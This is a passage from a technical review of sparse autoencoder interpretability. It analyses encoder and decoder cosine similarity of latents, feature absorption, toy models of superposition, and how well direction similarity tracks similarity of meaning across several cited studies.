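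O'Neill and colleagues also found that the encoder-decoder cosine was lower for latents with a close neighbour in the dictionary, as the interference account predicts. A single neighbour is unlikely to explain the average, because in the noise-free case an encoder-decoder cosine of 0.57 would require a neighbour whose decoder vector has a cosine of 0.82 with the latent's own. Many weaker overlaps, or a few directions of high variance, would produce the same figure more easily.

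Absorption can produce the same geometry even when there is no interference to remove. Suppose the model represents "begins with L" and "lion" as perpendicular unit vectors $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{l}$, and the word "lion" activates both. An autoencoder can use one fewer active latent on "lion" if the lion latent writes both directions, with decoder vector $(\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{l})/\sqrt{2}$ and encoder vector $\sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{l}$. The general latent keeps the decoder vector $\mathbf{g}$ but needs the encoder vector $\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{l}$ to stay inactive on "lion". The decoder cosine is 0.71, the encoder cosine is −0.71, and each latent's own two vectors have a cosine of 0.71. The ideal detector gives the same values for two overlapping features. We therefore cannot tell from the weights alone whether an encoder vector is removing interference or creating a gap in what its latent detects.

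### Encoder vectors and the mean activation

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* offers another explanation for the difference, based on how tightly activation vectors cluster around their mean direction. A region covering 1% to 33% of the sphere typically contains 95% of them, while uniformly spread vectors would need 95% of the sphere. A latent whose encoder vector was close to the mean direction would fire on nearly every input, so encoder vectors must be almost perpendicular to the mean for latents to stay sparse, and the measured median angles are 88 to 93 degrees. The paper concludes that sparsity, rather than meaning, mainly determines encoder directions, and that encoder cosines are therefore unsuitable for measuring redundancy.

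The measurements are weak evidence for this conclusion. Decoder vectors are just as close to perpendicular, with median angles of 90 to 94 degrees to the same mean, even though they do not determine how often a latent fires. In 768 dimensions, about two thirds of random directions lie within 2.1 degrees of a right angle to any given vector, so we would expect angles near 90 degrees without any pressure from sparsity.

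If $\mathbf{m}$ is the mean activation, the encoder sum is $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{m} + b$ plus a part that varies from input to input. A sufficiently negative bias $b$ can cancel the constant part however closely $\mathbf{w}$ aligns with $\mathbf{m}$, so sparsity does not require $\mathbf{w}$ to be perpendicular to $\mathbf{m}$. Even if sparsity did force every encoder vector to be perpendicular to the mean, it would remove only one of 768 dimensions. Two vectors perpendicular to the same direction can still have any cosine with each other, so this shared constraint would not explain why two encoder vectors are similar.

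### Encoder cosines when decoder vectors are similar

The encoder cosines that *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports for pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 are more informative. Their mean was 0.428 among the quarter of latents that contribute most to total activation and 0.661 among the rest. In the noise-free ideal, both means would be −0.7 or lower.

The background variance is enough to make the encoder cosines positive. For a decoder cosine of 0.7, the formula gives an encoder cosine of 0.428 when the background has about 2.5 times the variance of each latent's strength, and 0.661 when it has about 18 times. It makes sense that the most active latents have the lower encoder cosine, because their strengths vary most and their encoders gain more from rejecting each other's signals. This is only a consistency check and doesn't test the explanation. Some of these pairs may also be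 near-copies of one latent, in which case there would be no reason for their encoders to differ. Correlated strengths would also bring the encoder vectors closer together when there is background noise.

A component common to all encoder vectors explains little of the result. Over all pairs, regardless of decoder cosine, the mean encoder cosine was 0.056 in the most active quarter of latents and between 0.109 and 0.135 in the others, so the less active latents share a component with a length of roughly 0.35. Part of this component may come from rare latents with almost identical encoder directions, which *Dying Features in Dictionary Learning* (Templeton, Batson and Henighan) discusses. Correcting for such a component, as in the previous section, lowers 0.661 only to about 0.61 and 0.428 to about 0.39.

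### Whether sparsity removes encoder duplicates

Bussmann and Leask cited interference as their reason for comparing decoder vectors instead of encoder vectors. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* adds the argument that training should eliminate latents with duplicate encoder vectors. Such latents fire on the same inputs at the same strength, so a single latent whose decoder vector is the sum of theirs, $\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{d}_j$, could replace both and give the same reconstruction with a lower sparsity penalty. Latents with duplicate decoder vectors can survive because no term in the usual objective directly penalizes similar decoder vectors. By this argument, decoder cosine alone is enough to find redundant latents.

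Different biases defeat the first step. Let two latents have the same encoder vector, and let $s$ be its dot product with the input. If one latent fires above $s = 1$ and the other above $s = 3$, their joint contribution is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)\,\mathbf{d}_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(s-3)\,\mathbf{d}_2.$$

At $s = 2$ this is $\mathbf{d}_1$, and at $s = 5$ it is $4\mathbf{d}_1 + 2\mathbf{d}_2$. A single latent can only move the reconstruction along one straight line, so it cannot replace a pair whose combined direction changes at $s = 3$. Even if $\mathbf{d}_1 = \mathbf{d}_2$, one latent cannot reproduce the change in slope. The pair would be useful for a feature whose direction or scale changes with its intensity, and the cosine between its encoder vectors would be exactly 1. Two latents can be merged exactly only if their encoder vectors point the same way and their ratios of bias to encoder length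 match.

How much a merger lowers the sparsity penalty also depends on the form of the penalty. If the penalty is on total activation and decoder vectors have length one, two latents that both fire at $h$ add $2h$ to the penalty, while a merged latent adds $h\sqrt{2+2c}$, where $c$ is the cosine between their decoder vectors. Merging lowers this amount by 29% when $c$ is 0 and by 8% when $c$ is 0.7. It makes no difference when $c$ is 1, so this penalty does not favor merging two latents with identical encoder and decoder vectors.

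A penalty on the sum of activations can even help create duplicate latents. Suppose two latents have equal encoders and different decoders. Rotating both decoder vectors towards their sum and reducing both activations to match keeps the reconstruction the same and steadily lowers the penalty, until the two latents are complete duplicates. A penalty on the number of active latents does favour a single latent, as does a limit of $k$ active latents. But the penalty on the number falls only once one of the two latents stops firing, so training may not reach that solution in small steps.

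The argument supports only a narrower claim, that sparsity discourages pairs of latents with equal encoders, matching thresholds and different decoders. Sparsity does not guarantee that a trained dictionary has no encoder duplicates, or that a search by decoder cosine would find all of them. Decoder cosine is still the natural measure of whether two latents write in the same direction, regardless of which pairs training removes.

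### Encoder cosine as evidence of shared firing

There is a good case for comparing encoder vectors to judge whether two latents fire on the same inputs, because with ReLU activations, whether a latent fires on a given input depends only on its encoder vector and bias. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes two latents for determiners that have a decoder cosine of 0.74 but an encoder cosine of 0.21, and they mostly fire on different inputs.

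How often two latents fire together depends on their thresholds as well as their encoder cosine. Suppose that activation vectors vary equally in every direction with a normal distribution, and that each latent fires when its encoder sum is more than three standard deviations above its mean. Each latent then fires on 0.13% of inputs. When one fires, the other also fires about 6% of the time if the encoder cosine is 0.5, and about 45% of the time if it is 0.9. At 0.5, the latents fire together far more often than chance but still usually fire separately, and even at 0.9 they fire separately too often to be treated as interchangeable.

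Real activations vary unevenly, and the plain encoder cosine ignores this. The correlation between the two encoder sums is

$$\frac{\mathbf{w}_i^\top C\,\mathbf{w}_j}{\sqrt{(\mathbf{w}_i^\top C\,\mathbf{w}_i)\,(\mathbf{w}_j^\top C\,\mathbf{w}_j)}},$$

which equals the cosine when all directions have the same variance. In the example with a decoder cosine of 0.6, the encoder cosine is −0.6 but this correlation is 0, because the two detectors recover strengths that are uncorrelated. A negative encoder cosine may mean only that each latent is correcting for the other. Weighting by $C$ removes that effect at modest cost, since one can estimate $C$ once from a sample of activations and use it for every pair. It still leaves out the biases and, in autoencoders that keep the $k$ largest activations, the competition from other latents.

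### Matching dictionaries by encoder and by decoder

Two latents in the same dictionary contribute to the same reconstruction, so each one's encoder may have to filter out interference from the other. This doesn't apply to latents in separately trained dictionaries. If both dictionaries capture the same feature from the same model, the ideal-detector formula gives both latents the same encoder vector, because $C$ describes the model's activations and not the dictionary. Encoder cosines should therefore match decoder cosines much more closely across training runs than within a dictionary.

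Paulo and Belrose found this pattern in their two Pythia-160M dictionaries, which had 32,768 latents each and were trained on the same data in the same order. The encoder and decoder cosines of matched latents were strongly correlated. The average cosine was 0.72 for latents that had the same partner in the encoder and decoder matchings, and 0.33 for those that had different partners. The nearest of 32,768 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.15, so the 0.33 average is higher than uniformly random directions would give but well below the usual threshold of 0.7.

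When the encoder and decoder matchings disagreed, both cosines were usually low. Most disagreements therefore seem to involve latents with no close counterpart in the other dictionary, which the algorithm pairs anyway because it must pair every latent. Latents whose encoder vector clearly matches one latent and whose decoder vector clearly matches another appear to be uncommon. Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared only if both matchings agree, which would exclude these cases as well as the poor matches.

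A similar pattern appears when the training data differ. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) matched latents from Gemma Scope to latents from an autoencoder trained only on medical text. Most latents with a high decoder cosine also had a high encoder cosine, but a smaller group matched different latents by encoder cosine than by decoder cosine. The formula no longer predicts identical encoder vectors for a shared feature in this case, because medical text produces activations with a different covariance.

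Dictionaries trained to preserve the model's output are a harder test. Changes in many directions barely affect the output, so two training runs might produce different decoder vectors for latents that fire on the same inputs. An informal check of the dictionaries that Braun and colleagues trained measured how much the firing of latents overlapped across random seeds. The overlap was much lower for the output-trained dictionaries than for ordinary ones. Their latents therefore differed across seeds in which inputs they fired on, and not just in harmless changes to their decoder vectors.

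## What models with known features show

Two latents in a sparse autoencoder trained on a language model can have similar decoder vectors because the model represents two features in similar directions, or because the autoencoder mixed the features. These causes are hard to tell apart because nobody has a list of the model's true features. In small artificial models, researchers choose the features themselves, so they can study each cause separately.

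### Where a small network places its features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set the pattern for this work. Their network takes a list of feature strengths, compresses it into fewer numbers than there are features, and tries to restore the original list. It stands in for the language model, not for the sparse autoencoder. Each feature $i$ has a direction $\mathbf{u}_i$ in the compressed space, and training decides where those directions go. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, reuse the design and write the restored strength of a feature as

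$$\hat{z}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|\mathbf{u}_i\|^2 z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (\mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{u}_j)\, z_j + b_i\Big),$$

where $z_i$ is the true strength and $b_i$ a bias. The first term is the feature's own signal, and the sum is the interference from all the others.

The simplest case has two features, each either absent (0) or present (1), one dimension to store them in, and no biases. If the network stores them in opposite directions, at 1 and −1, a feature present alone has an output of 1 and the ReLU turns the other's −1 into 0, so the result is exact. When both are present, they cancel, both outputs are 0, and the squared error is 2. If the network stores them in the same direction instead, the best length for each is $1/\sqrt{2}$. Two features present together are then reproduced exactly, but one alone produces 0.5 in both outputs, a squared error of 0.5. Sharing a direction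 is therefore better only if the features occur together more than a quarter as often as exactly one of them occurs.

For two independent features stored in one dimension, each present 5% of the time, the average error is 0.005 with opposite directions and 0.048 with a shared one. If the features never occur together, opposite directions cause no error. With a second dimension, perpendicular directions become the better choice for correlated features because they restore every combination exactly. Elhage and colleagues found perpendicular directions for correlated features when there was room for them, and opposite directions for anticorrelated ones.

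Dictionaries trained on language models contain clusters of related latents, which this pattern does not explain. If language models followed the pattern throughout, features that often occur together would have cosines near 0, and a list of nearest neighbours would be a poor way to find them.

### Correlated words that help restore one another

Prieto and colleagues trace such clusters to correlations among many features at once. They take the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common function words, and record which of them appear in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. Each word is one feature, so the features are known exactly, and their correlations are those of real text. They then train a network of the kind described above on about 1.6 million blocks to compress each block's 10,000 zeros and ones into $m$ numbers and restore them.

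The reason correlation helps is easiest to see without the ReLU. The best linear network keeps the $m$ directions along which the data vary most (their principal components). Suppose the feature strengths, measured from their means, vary along only $m$ directions in the first place. The network then restores them exactly, and the interference on feature $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \neq i} (\mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{u}_j)\, z_j = (1 - \|\mathbf{u}_i\|^2)\, z_i.$$

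The interference is proportional to the signal and supplies exactly the part of the output that is missing because the feature's vector has length less than one. In the extreme case, where two features always occur together, each vector has a squared length of one half, and each output gets half of its value from the other feature.

Real text has this structure only approximately, so some interference is harmful. In the trained networks, a negative bias and the ReLU suppress much of this interference. "Christmas" alone in the input produces an output of 0.2 instead of 1. Words such as "December" and "Day" raise that output, and in 81% of the validation blocks that contain "Christmas", the surrounding words improve the result. When those words appear without "Christmas", the bias keeps the "Christmas" output low. "Beatles" depends on context even more. Alone it produces almost no output, but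 in real text the network explains more than half of the variance in whether the word is present.

Features can have similar directions because they occur in the same texts, even if the network barely represents either one separately. Prieto and colleagues found that words for which the network explained less than 30% of the variance still clustered by topic. In a network with 200 dimensions, words from medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed separate groups within a larger science cluster, although the network reconstructed many of them only partly. We can therefore infer a word's topic from its close neighbours, but not that the model represents the word precisely.

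### The same data under different constraints

How close the directions of two correlated features end up also depends on the network's capacity. Prieto and colleagues tested this with 12 artificial features arranged in a cycle, like the months. Each sample has a central month, and other months are less likely to appear the further they are from it. With the default settings, a sample centred on January contains January about 95% of the time, February 91%, April 12% and July 0.1%.

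With fewer than six dimensions, the network with a ReLU arranged the months in a circle, much as the linear network did. From six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, while the linear network kept the circular structure. With twelve dimensions, each feature's direction was almost perpendicular to the others. The cosines below are for ideal versions of these layouts, assuming that each opposite pair consists of months half a year apart.

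| Dimensions | Layout | Adjacent months | Months half a year apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Circle | 0.87 | −1 |
| 6 | Six opposite pairs | 0 | −1 |
| 12 | All perpendicular | 0 | 0 |

January and February occur together equally often in all three cases, so their cosine falls from 0.87 to 0 only because the network has more dimensions. Results were similar for data with a figure-of-eight or spherical correlation structure, where the two kinds of network matched at two or three dimensions and diverged at larger sizes.

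The word networks changed in the same way. Verbs, proper names and sports terms formed distinct clusters at 200 dimensions and weaker ones at 800. The distinct clusters returned at 800 dimensions when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Relying on the ReLU to remove interference requires each feature's vector to have a length of about one, so the squared lengths of 10,000 features add up to about 10,000. Projecting the data onto $m$ shared directions requires a total squared length of only $m$. Weight decay therefore favours solutions in which correlated features share directions, and language models are usually trained with it.

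Most of the evidence for these clusters is visual, from two-dimensional maps that keep near neighbours together. The maps are coloured by categories that a language model proposed and the researchers corrected. They show which words are neighbours but not how large their cosines are. Two other mapping methods gave the same clusters, as did a small transformer trained to predict which words had already appeared in a text. The transformer is only slightly closer to a real language model, because its task is also to keep track of a bag of words.

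Features within one network can also be at different stages. As the number of dimensions grew, the months became nearly perpendicular, while the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, still overlapped in an ordered pattern. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout recovered the 522 most frequent words to a set standard, and another 4,073 words met that standard only with the ReLU. The same cosine may therefore mean different things for common and rare features in a single model.

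### Closeness without co-occurrence

Two features may also have similar directions because the task requires the model to use a quantity that is similar for both. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction from one US city to another, for the 1,000 largest cities. Each pair of cities appeared at most once, so the data contained no pattern of cities occurring together. A linear readout of the network's learned vectors still explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of cities not used to fit the readout. Nearby cities have similar components along the readout's directions because the task requires their positions. This arrangement would also appear in a network with plenty of dimensions.

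*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between incidental and structural interference. Interference is incidental when unrelated features, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, share dimensions because they almost never occur together. It is structural when features share dimensions because they are related, as the days of the week might.

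In one illustration, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in one plane, and "heads" and "tails" lie at opposite ends of an axis perpendicular to that plane. Any two of the hand signs have a cosine of −0.5, heads and tails have a cosine of −1, and a hand sign and a side of the coin have a cosine of 0. Every related pair therefore has a lower cosine than any unrelated pair.

Ivanov and colleagues propose looking at which subspaces each feature occupies instead of comparing features in pairs. In the example, this groups the three hand signs together and the two sides of the coin together, whether their cosines are positive or negative. It would also group unrelated features that share a subspace to save room, so other evidence is needed to tell why features share one.

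### Agreement between training runs

If the data determine which features are close, the same features should be close in networks trained from different random starting weights. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this in small classifiers in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input contains evidence for several classes. The network compresses the input through a layer with a third as many dimensions as classes, then must identify the class with the most evidence. For each kind of data, they trained ten networks, listed the cosines between all pairs of class vectors in each network, and correlated the lists for all 45 pairs of networks.

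The experiments compared three kinds of data. In the first, all inputs were independent. In the second, the classes were paired, and the inputs of paired classes became active together. In the third, the classes formed a cycle in which neighbours often became active together, so the correlations linked every class to the rest.

| Classes | Dimensions | Independent | Paired | Cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
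| 6 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

A correlation of 0.17 means that the cosines in one network account for about 3% of the variation in another's. So when features are independent, chance in training largely determines which pairs end up close. With cyclic correlations, the shared variation is between 64% and 85%. The paired data fall in between, partly because the pairing fixes so few of the cosines (3 of 15 with six classes, and only 15 of 435 with thirty). An accidental overlap makes one feature interfere with the reading of the other in that network, but it gives no information about how the two features are related in the data.

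Features that occur together are not necessarily close, even when agreement is high. Paired classes in these networks ended up perpendicular, as correlated features did for Elhage and colleagues, whereas correlated words in the bag-of-words networks clustered. The difference in tasks may explain this. "December" is useful evidence for "Christmas" when a network has to restore a list of words, but when it has to pick the class with the most evidence, a signal that leaks from one class to its partner can produce the wrong answer. The correlations also differ, since thousands of correlated words give the data a few shared directions and separate pairs do not. The two studies differ in both task and correlations, so we cannot say how much each contributes.

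Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. For ten classes of small photographs, agreement across five runs was between 0.80 and 0.99, and "cat" was closer to "dog" than to less similar classes. They then repeated the experiment with a network already trained on millions of other images, which made almost no mistakes. The class vectors were about equally spaced, and their order varied at random from run to run. Photographs of cats and dogs were as similar as before, but the network no longer confused them. The closeness of the vectors here seems to have reflected which classes were hard to tell apart.

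### Similarity created by absorption

The similarities so far came from the model's own features, but a sparse autoencoder can also give two latents similar decoder vectors when the underlying features are perpendicular. In the previous section's example, the latent for "lion" absorbed the feature "begins with L", and its decoder vector had a cosine of 0.71 with that of the general latent for that feature.

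That example gave both features the same strength. Suvorikova and colleagues let the general feature, with unit direction $\mathbf{g}$, have $c$ times the strength of the specific one, with perpendicular unit direction $\mathbf{s}$. The absorbing latent then has the decoder vector

$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{\mathbf{s} + c\,\mathbf{g}}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}.$$

The general latent's decoder vector is still $\mathbf{g}$, so the cosine between the two latents is

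$$\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{g} = \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}.$$

Now add a second specific feature with direction $\mathbf{t}$, perpendicular to both, whose latent absorbs the same general feature with the same weight. The only part that the two specific latents share is $c\,\mathbf{g}$, so their cosine is

$$\frac{(\mathbf{s}+c\,\mathbf{g})\cdot(\mathbf{t}+c\,\mathbf{g})}{1+c^2} = \frac{c^2}{1+c^2}.$$

| Weight c | General and specific latent | Two specific latents | Specific latent and its own feature |
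|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

At $c = 1$, the cosine similarity between the general and the specific latent is just above the usual threshold of 0.7, although the two latents never fire together and the model stores their features at right angles. Two specific latents pass the threshold once $c$ exceeds about 1.53. At $c = 1$ their cosine is 0.5, which is still far above what random directions would produce in GPT-2 small.

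If the general feature is "begins with L", the specific latents might be for "lion" and "lemon". Their similarity is evidence that the words share a first letter, but not that their meanings are related. If 500 latents for separate words all absorbed the same feature with $c = 1$, they would form 124,750 pairs with a cosine of 0.5.

Removing $\mathbf{g}$ from the specific latents would bring their cosine back to 0, but this requires knowing that $\mathbf{g}$ is the direction to remove. Subtracting the dictionary's average decoder vector would hardly help, because only a small fraction of its vectors contain $\mathbf{g}$.

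### Similarity created by the sparsity setting

Absorption requires one feature to imply another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that correlation between features is enough to make decoder vectors overlap if the autoencoder is allowed too few latents per input. They generate artificial activation vectors from perpendicular features, so any overlap must come from the autoencoder.

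Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest test has five features in 20 dimensions. Each is present on 40% of inputs, so two are present on average. Feature 0 is positively correlated with each of the other four, which are otherwise uncorrelated. An autoencoder allowed two active latents on average recovered all five features. They then started another autoencoder from that solution but allowed it only 1.8 active latents on average. During training, the latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0 but no component of one another's features. When the correlation with feature 0 was negative, they gained a negative component of it instead.

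A simplified case shows where the sign comes from. Suppose the latent for feature 1 can fire but none is available for feature 0, and both features have strength one when present. Let $q$ be the probability that feature 0 is present when feature 1 is, and $q'$ the probability when feature 1 is absent. The squared error is smallest if the autoencoder always writes the best guess about feature 0. Its constant vector supplies $q'$, and the latent for feature 1 adds the difference. The latent's decoder vector then points along

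$$\mathbf{d}_1 + (q - q')\,\mathbf{d}_0,$$

where $\mathbf{d}_0$ and $\mathbf{d}_1$ are the true directions. The added component is positive for correlated features, negative for anticorrelated ones and zero for independent ones.

With $q = 0.6$ and $q' = 0.3$, the latent's cosine with the direction of feature 0 is 0.29. A second latent with the same component along that direction would have a cosine of 0.08 with the first. The cosine is also 0.08 if both components are −0.3. Two latents can therefore become slightly more similar because neither of their features tends to occur with some third feature, even if the two have no direct connection.

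A larger test used 50 features with random correlations, with 11 present on average. An autoencoder limited to 5 active latents reached a mean squared error of 2.73. One with the correct decoder vectors and the same limit had a higher error, 4.88, so training on reconstruction error favours the mixed latents. Setting the limit too low caused mixing in every latent. A limit of 18, which is too high, also caused mixing but left many latents correct. Mixing can also persist after the limit is corrected. When training began with a limit of 2 and raised it gradually to 11, many latents were still wrong at the end, whereas lowering the limit from 20 to 11 gave the correct features.

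The mean absolute cosine between decoder vectors was lowest when the limit was set to the true value of 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a similar minimum in dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. It occurred at about 200 active latents per token, roughly where small groups of latents were best at classifying labelled texts. Most of the public dictionaries they surveyed have fewer than 100 active latents per token. If the result from the artificial model carries over, cosines in those dictionaries are partly a product of the sparsity setting, and one could check a suspicious pair by retraining with more active latents.

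Whether this carries over to a language model depends on how the model arranges its features. If the features are perpendicular, less overlap always means a more accurate dictionary. If the model stores correlated features close together, as the bag-of-words networks do, an accurate dictionary has to reproduce that overlap, and the setting with the lowest cosines may not be the right one. The agreement with classification performance supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's interpretation only indirectly, since the true features of those language models are unknown. Prieto and colleagues suggest using their networks to evaluate sparse autoencoders. Such a test could measure how much of the similarity between two latents was already in the model and how much the autoencoder added, because the direction of every word in these networks is known.

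## Do latents with similar directions have similar meanings?

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues claimed that latents of Claude 3 Sonnet with similar decoder vectors tend to have related meanings. They supported the claim with examples, and later studies have quantified the relationship.

### The neighbourhoods of 2024

Templeton and colleagues used decoder cosine to find the neighbours of three latents in all three of their dictionaries, and concluded that "distance in decoder space maps roughly onto relatedness in concept space". Near a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, they found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite National Park were further away, and latents for tourist attractions in other countries, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. Around a latent for immunology, they found groups of latents for weakened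 immune systems, particular diseases and vaccines. A group for legal and social immunity was some distance away, so part of the similarity may come from a shared word. The groups around the third latent, for inner conflict, were less distinct.

They gave no statistic for this. They picked the three latents because they found them interesting, and had already singled out the bridge latent as having a straightforward meaning. They also knew which latents were neighbours when they judged whether the meanings were related. Part of the evidence was visual. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) notes that both this study and Anthropic's earlier one used two-dimensional maps, made with a method called UMAP, which do not show the cosines themselves.

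In a counterexample from the same survey, the two larger dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes, but the smallest had no counterpart in that neighbourhood, and none of its latents nearest to the group seemed related to earthquakes. Every latent has a nearest neighbour, even if the dictionary contains nothing related to it.

### A test on 95,206 pairs

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Riteng Zhang and Xiaoqian Wang tested statistically whether latents with similar decoder directions have similar explanations. For each latent, they collected the contexts in which it fired most strongly and cut each one to a window of 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens around the strongest activation. A language model explained each latent from these contexts, and they used Sentence-BERT, a text-embedding model, to measure how similar the explanations were. They then sorted pairs of latents from the same dictionary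 into bins by decoder cosine similarity and averaged the explanation similarity in each bin.

The test covered 136 dictionaries of seven types, for language models with at most a few billion parameters. With eight-token windows, it included 95,206 pairs of latents, an average of 700 per dictionary. Mean explanation similarity rose steadily with decoder cosine. Over all pairs, the Spearman correlation between explanation similarity and decoder cosine was 0.42, where 1 means that the pairs rank in the same order on both measures and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. Within individual dictionaries, the correlation was positive in 130 of the 136, with a median of about 0.43.

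The results for individual dictionaries are the most convincing. A pooled correlation can arise because some dictionaries have both higher cosines and more uniform explanations than others, but that can't explain a similar correlation within each dictionary. The reported p-value, below 10⁻¹⁰, adds little because a correlation of about 0.02 would reach it with this many independent pairs. Many of the pairs also share a latent, so they aren't independent.

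### What a correlation of 0.42 allows

A rank correlation of 0.42 means that decoder cosine accounts for about 18% of the variation in the ranking by explanation similarity. The following figures assume that the two measures follow a joint normal distribution after rescaling. Given two randomly chosen pairs of latents, the pair with the higher decoder cosine has the more similar explanations 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among the 10% of pairs with the highest cosines, 28% are also in the top 10% by explanation similarity, compared with 10% by chance, but 20% have less similar explanations than the median pair.

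Bin averages hide this variation. As an invented example, suppose explanation similarity is 0.8 for pairs with related meanings and 0.2 for the rest. If 10% of the pairs in one bin are related and 30% in the next, the average rises from 0.26 to 0.38, even though 70% of the pairs in the higher bin are unrelated.

Zhang and Wang call decoder cosine a "defensible" proxy for semantic alignment, and say that pairs with a cosine above 0.7 also have similar meanings according to the latents' explanations. Their evidence supports this on average. To judge a single pair, we would need to know what share of the pairs above 0.7 have related meanings, and we can't work that out from the correlation or the bin averages.

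A modest correlation is compatible with the convincing neighbourhoods that Anthropic found, even if cosine is a poor guide to most pairs. Those neighbours were the closest among millions of latents, so their cosines were much higher than those of the top tenth of pairs. If the same normal relation held at such high cosines, a pair with a one-in-a-million cosine would be expected to have an explanation similarity about two standard deviations above average.

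### How the method could raise or lower the figure

The choice of pairs probably matters most. Most pairs in a dictionary have cosines near zero, so cosines vary much more in a sample with many high values than in the dictionary as a whole, and more variation produces a higher correlation. Suppose the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.3 in the sample and 0.05 in the whole dictionary (again, invented figures). A linear relation that gave a correlation of 0.42 in the sample would give only about 0.08 in the whole dictionary.

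One of the filters probably lowered the correlation rather than raising it. Zhang and Wang kept only pairs with "sufficiently distinct" decoder directions, without giving a cut-off. If this removed near-copies, it removed the pairs whose explanations should agree most.

Short windows favour explanations about words and grammar over explanations about topics. For example, two latents that fire on "bank", one in texts about money and the other in texts about rivers, could get the same explanation from eight tokens of context. This bias raises the correlation if latents with similar decoder vectors mostly share words, and lowers it if they mostly share topics. The trend looked much the same with windows of up to 64 tokens, so window length is unlikely to explain the whole result.

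Vague explanations can also raise or lower the correlation. If their errors are random, they make the relation look weaker than it is. Suppose that similarities from a second, independently written set of explanations correlated at 0.6 with those from the first. Without the random errors, the correlation would then be roughly 0.42/√0.6, or 0.54.

But the errors may not be random. The latents that contribute most to total activation have more close neighbours than others, and their explanations are slightly less accurate. If many of them share a stock explanation, such as "common function words", pairs with high cosines will have similar explanations even when the latents differ. Comparing only pairs that are about equally active would reduce this problem, and a language model with random weights would again be a useful baseline.

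### Latents matched across training runs

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compared explanations of latents from separate training runs. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, changing only the random starting weights, and used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the latents of two runs one-to-one. For each latent they sampled, GPT-4.1 wrote an explanation based on the ten text segments that activated it most strongly in a set of 100,000 texts. GPT-4.1 then scored the similarity of the two explanations in each pair from 1 to 10. Each average below covers 20 pairs.

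| Decoder cosine of the match | Matched pairs | Mean similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 to 0.11 | 34 | 1.71 |
| 0.11 to 0.19 | 311 | 2.19 |
| 0.19 to 0.34 | 975 | 3.27 |
| 0.34 to 0.58 | 1,423 | 4.12 |
| 0.58 to 1.00 | 13,640 | 8.28 |

About 83% of the matches are in the top range, where the explanations are usually nearly equivalent. That range is too wide to show whether anything changes at 0.7, the usual threshold. Some of the published examples have nearly identical explanations despite low cosines. Two latents for the word "yellow" scored 9 with a cosine below 0.34, and two for "births" in Wikipedia category tags scored 10 with a cosine below 0.58. Both pairs would have been counted as different with a threshold of 0.7.

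These scores do not apply to neighbours within one dictionary. Two runs on the same data learn many of the same features, so the best match for a latent in another run is often a second copy of it. Both copies fire most strongly on nearly the same texts, so GPT-4.1 writes nearly the same explanation for both. A second copy is less useful within one dictionary, so two latents there with a cosine of 0.7 are more likely to represent different features and have decoder vectors that share a component. Even before we look at the cosine, a pair matched across runs is much more likely to represent the same feature than a pair within one dictionary. Neuronpedia's lists of similar latents can show neighbours from the same dictionary, and the score of 8.28 for matches across runs is weak evidence about those neighbours.

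A low cosine between matched latents may also result from the one-to-one matching. Paulo and Belrose compared the Hungarian algorithm's pairs with those obtained by matching each latent to the one with the highest cosine in the other dictionary. When the second method gave a latent a higher cosine, the Hungarian algorithm had paired that latent's closest match with a different latent. A poor match therefore does not show that the other dictionary lacks a related latent.

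How often a latent fires may explain part of the pattern. In the same experiment, latents that fired on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million had a mean matched cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for those that fired on more than 26,700. If rare latents are also harder to explain, their explanations will differ more for reasons unrelated to direction. GPT-4.1 both wrote and compared the explanations, so the scores depend on a single model.

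### Machine-written explanations as a yardstick

Both studies treat similar explanations as a sign of similar meaning, but the explanations describe only a latent's strongest activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an informal critique, argues that names based on these examples give a false sense of security, because the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent fires mostly on text unrelated to the bridge. So two latents can share their strongest examples and still differ on most of the inputs where they fire.

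To measure how well explanations predict activations, Zhang and Wang gave a language model an explanation and three new examples, and asked it to rank the examples by activation. The latent had fired strongly on one example, moderately on another, and weakly or not at all on the third. On average, the model ranked all three correctly 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents that contribute most to total activation, and 64.1% of the time for the others. Guessing would give 17%, so the explanations are clearly informative, but the model still got the order wrong in more than a third of cases.

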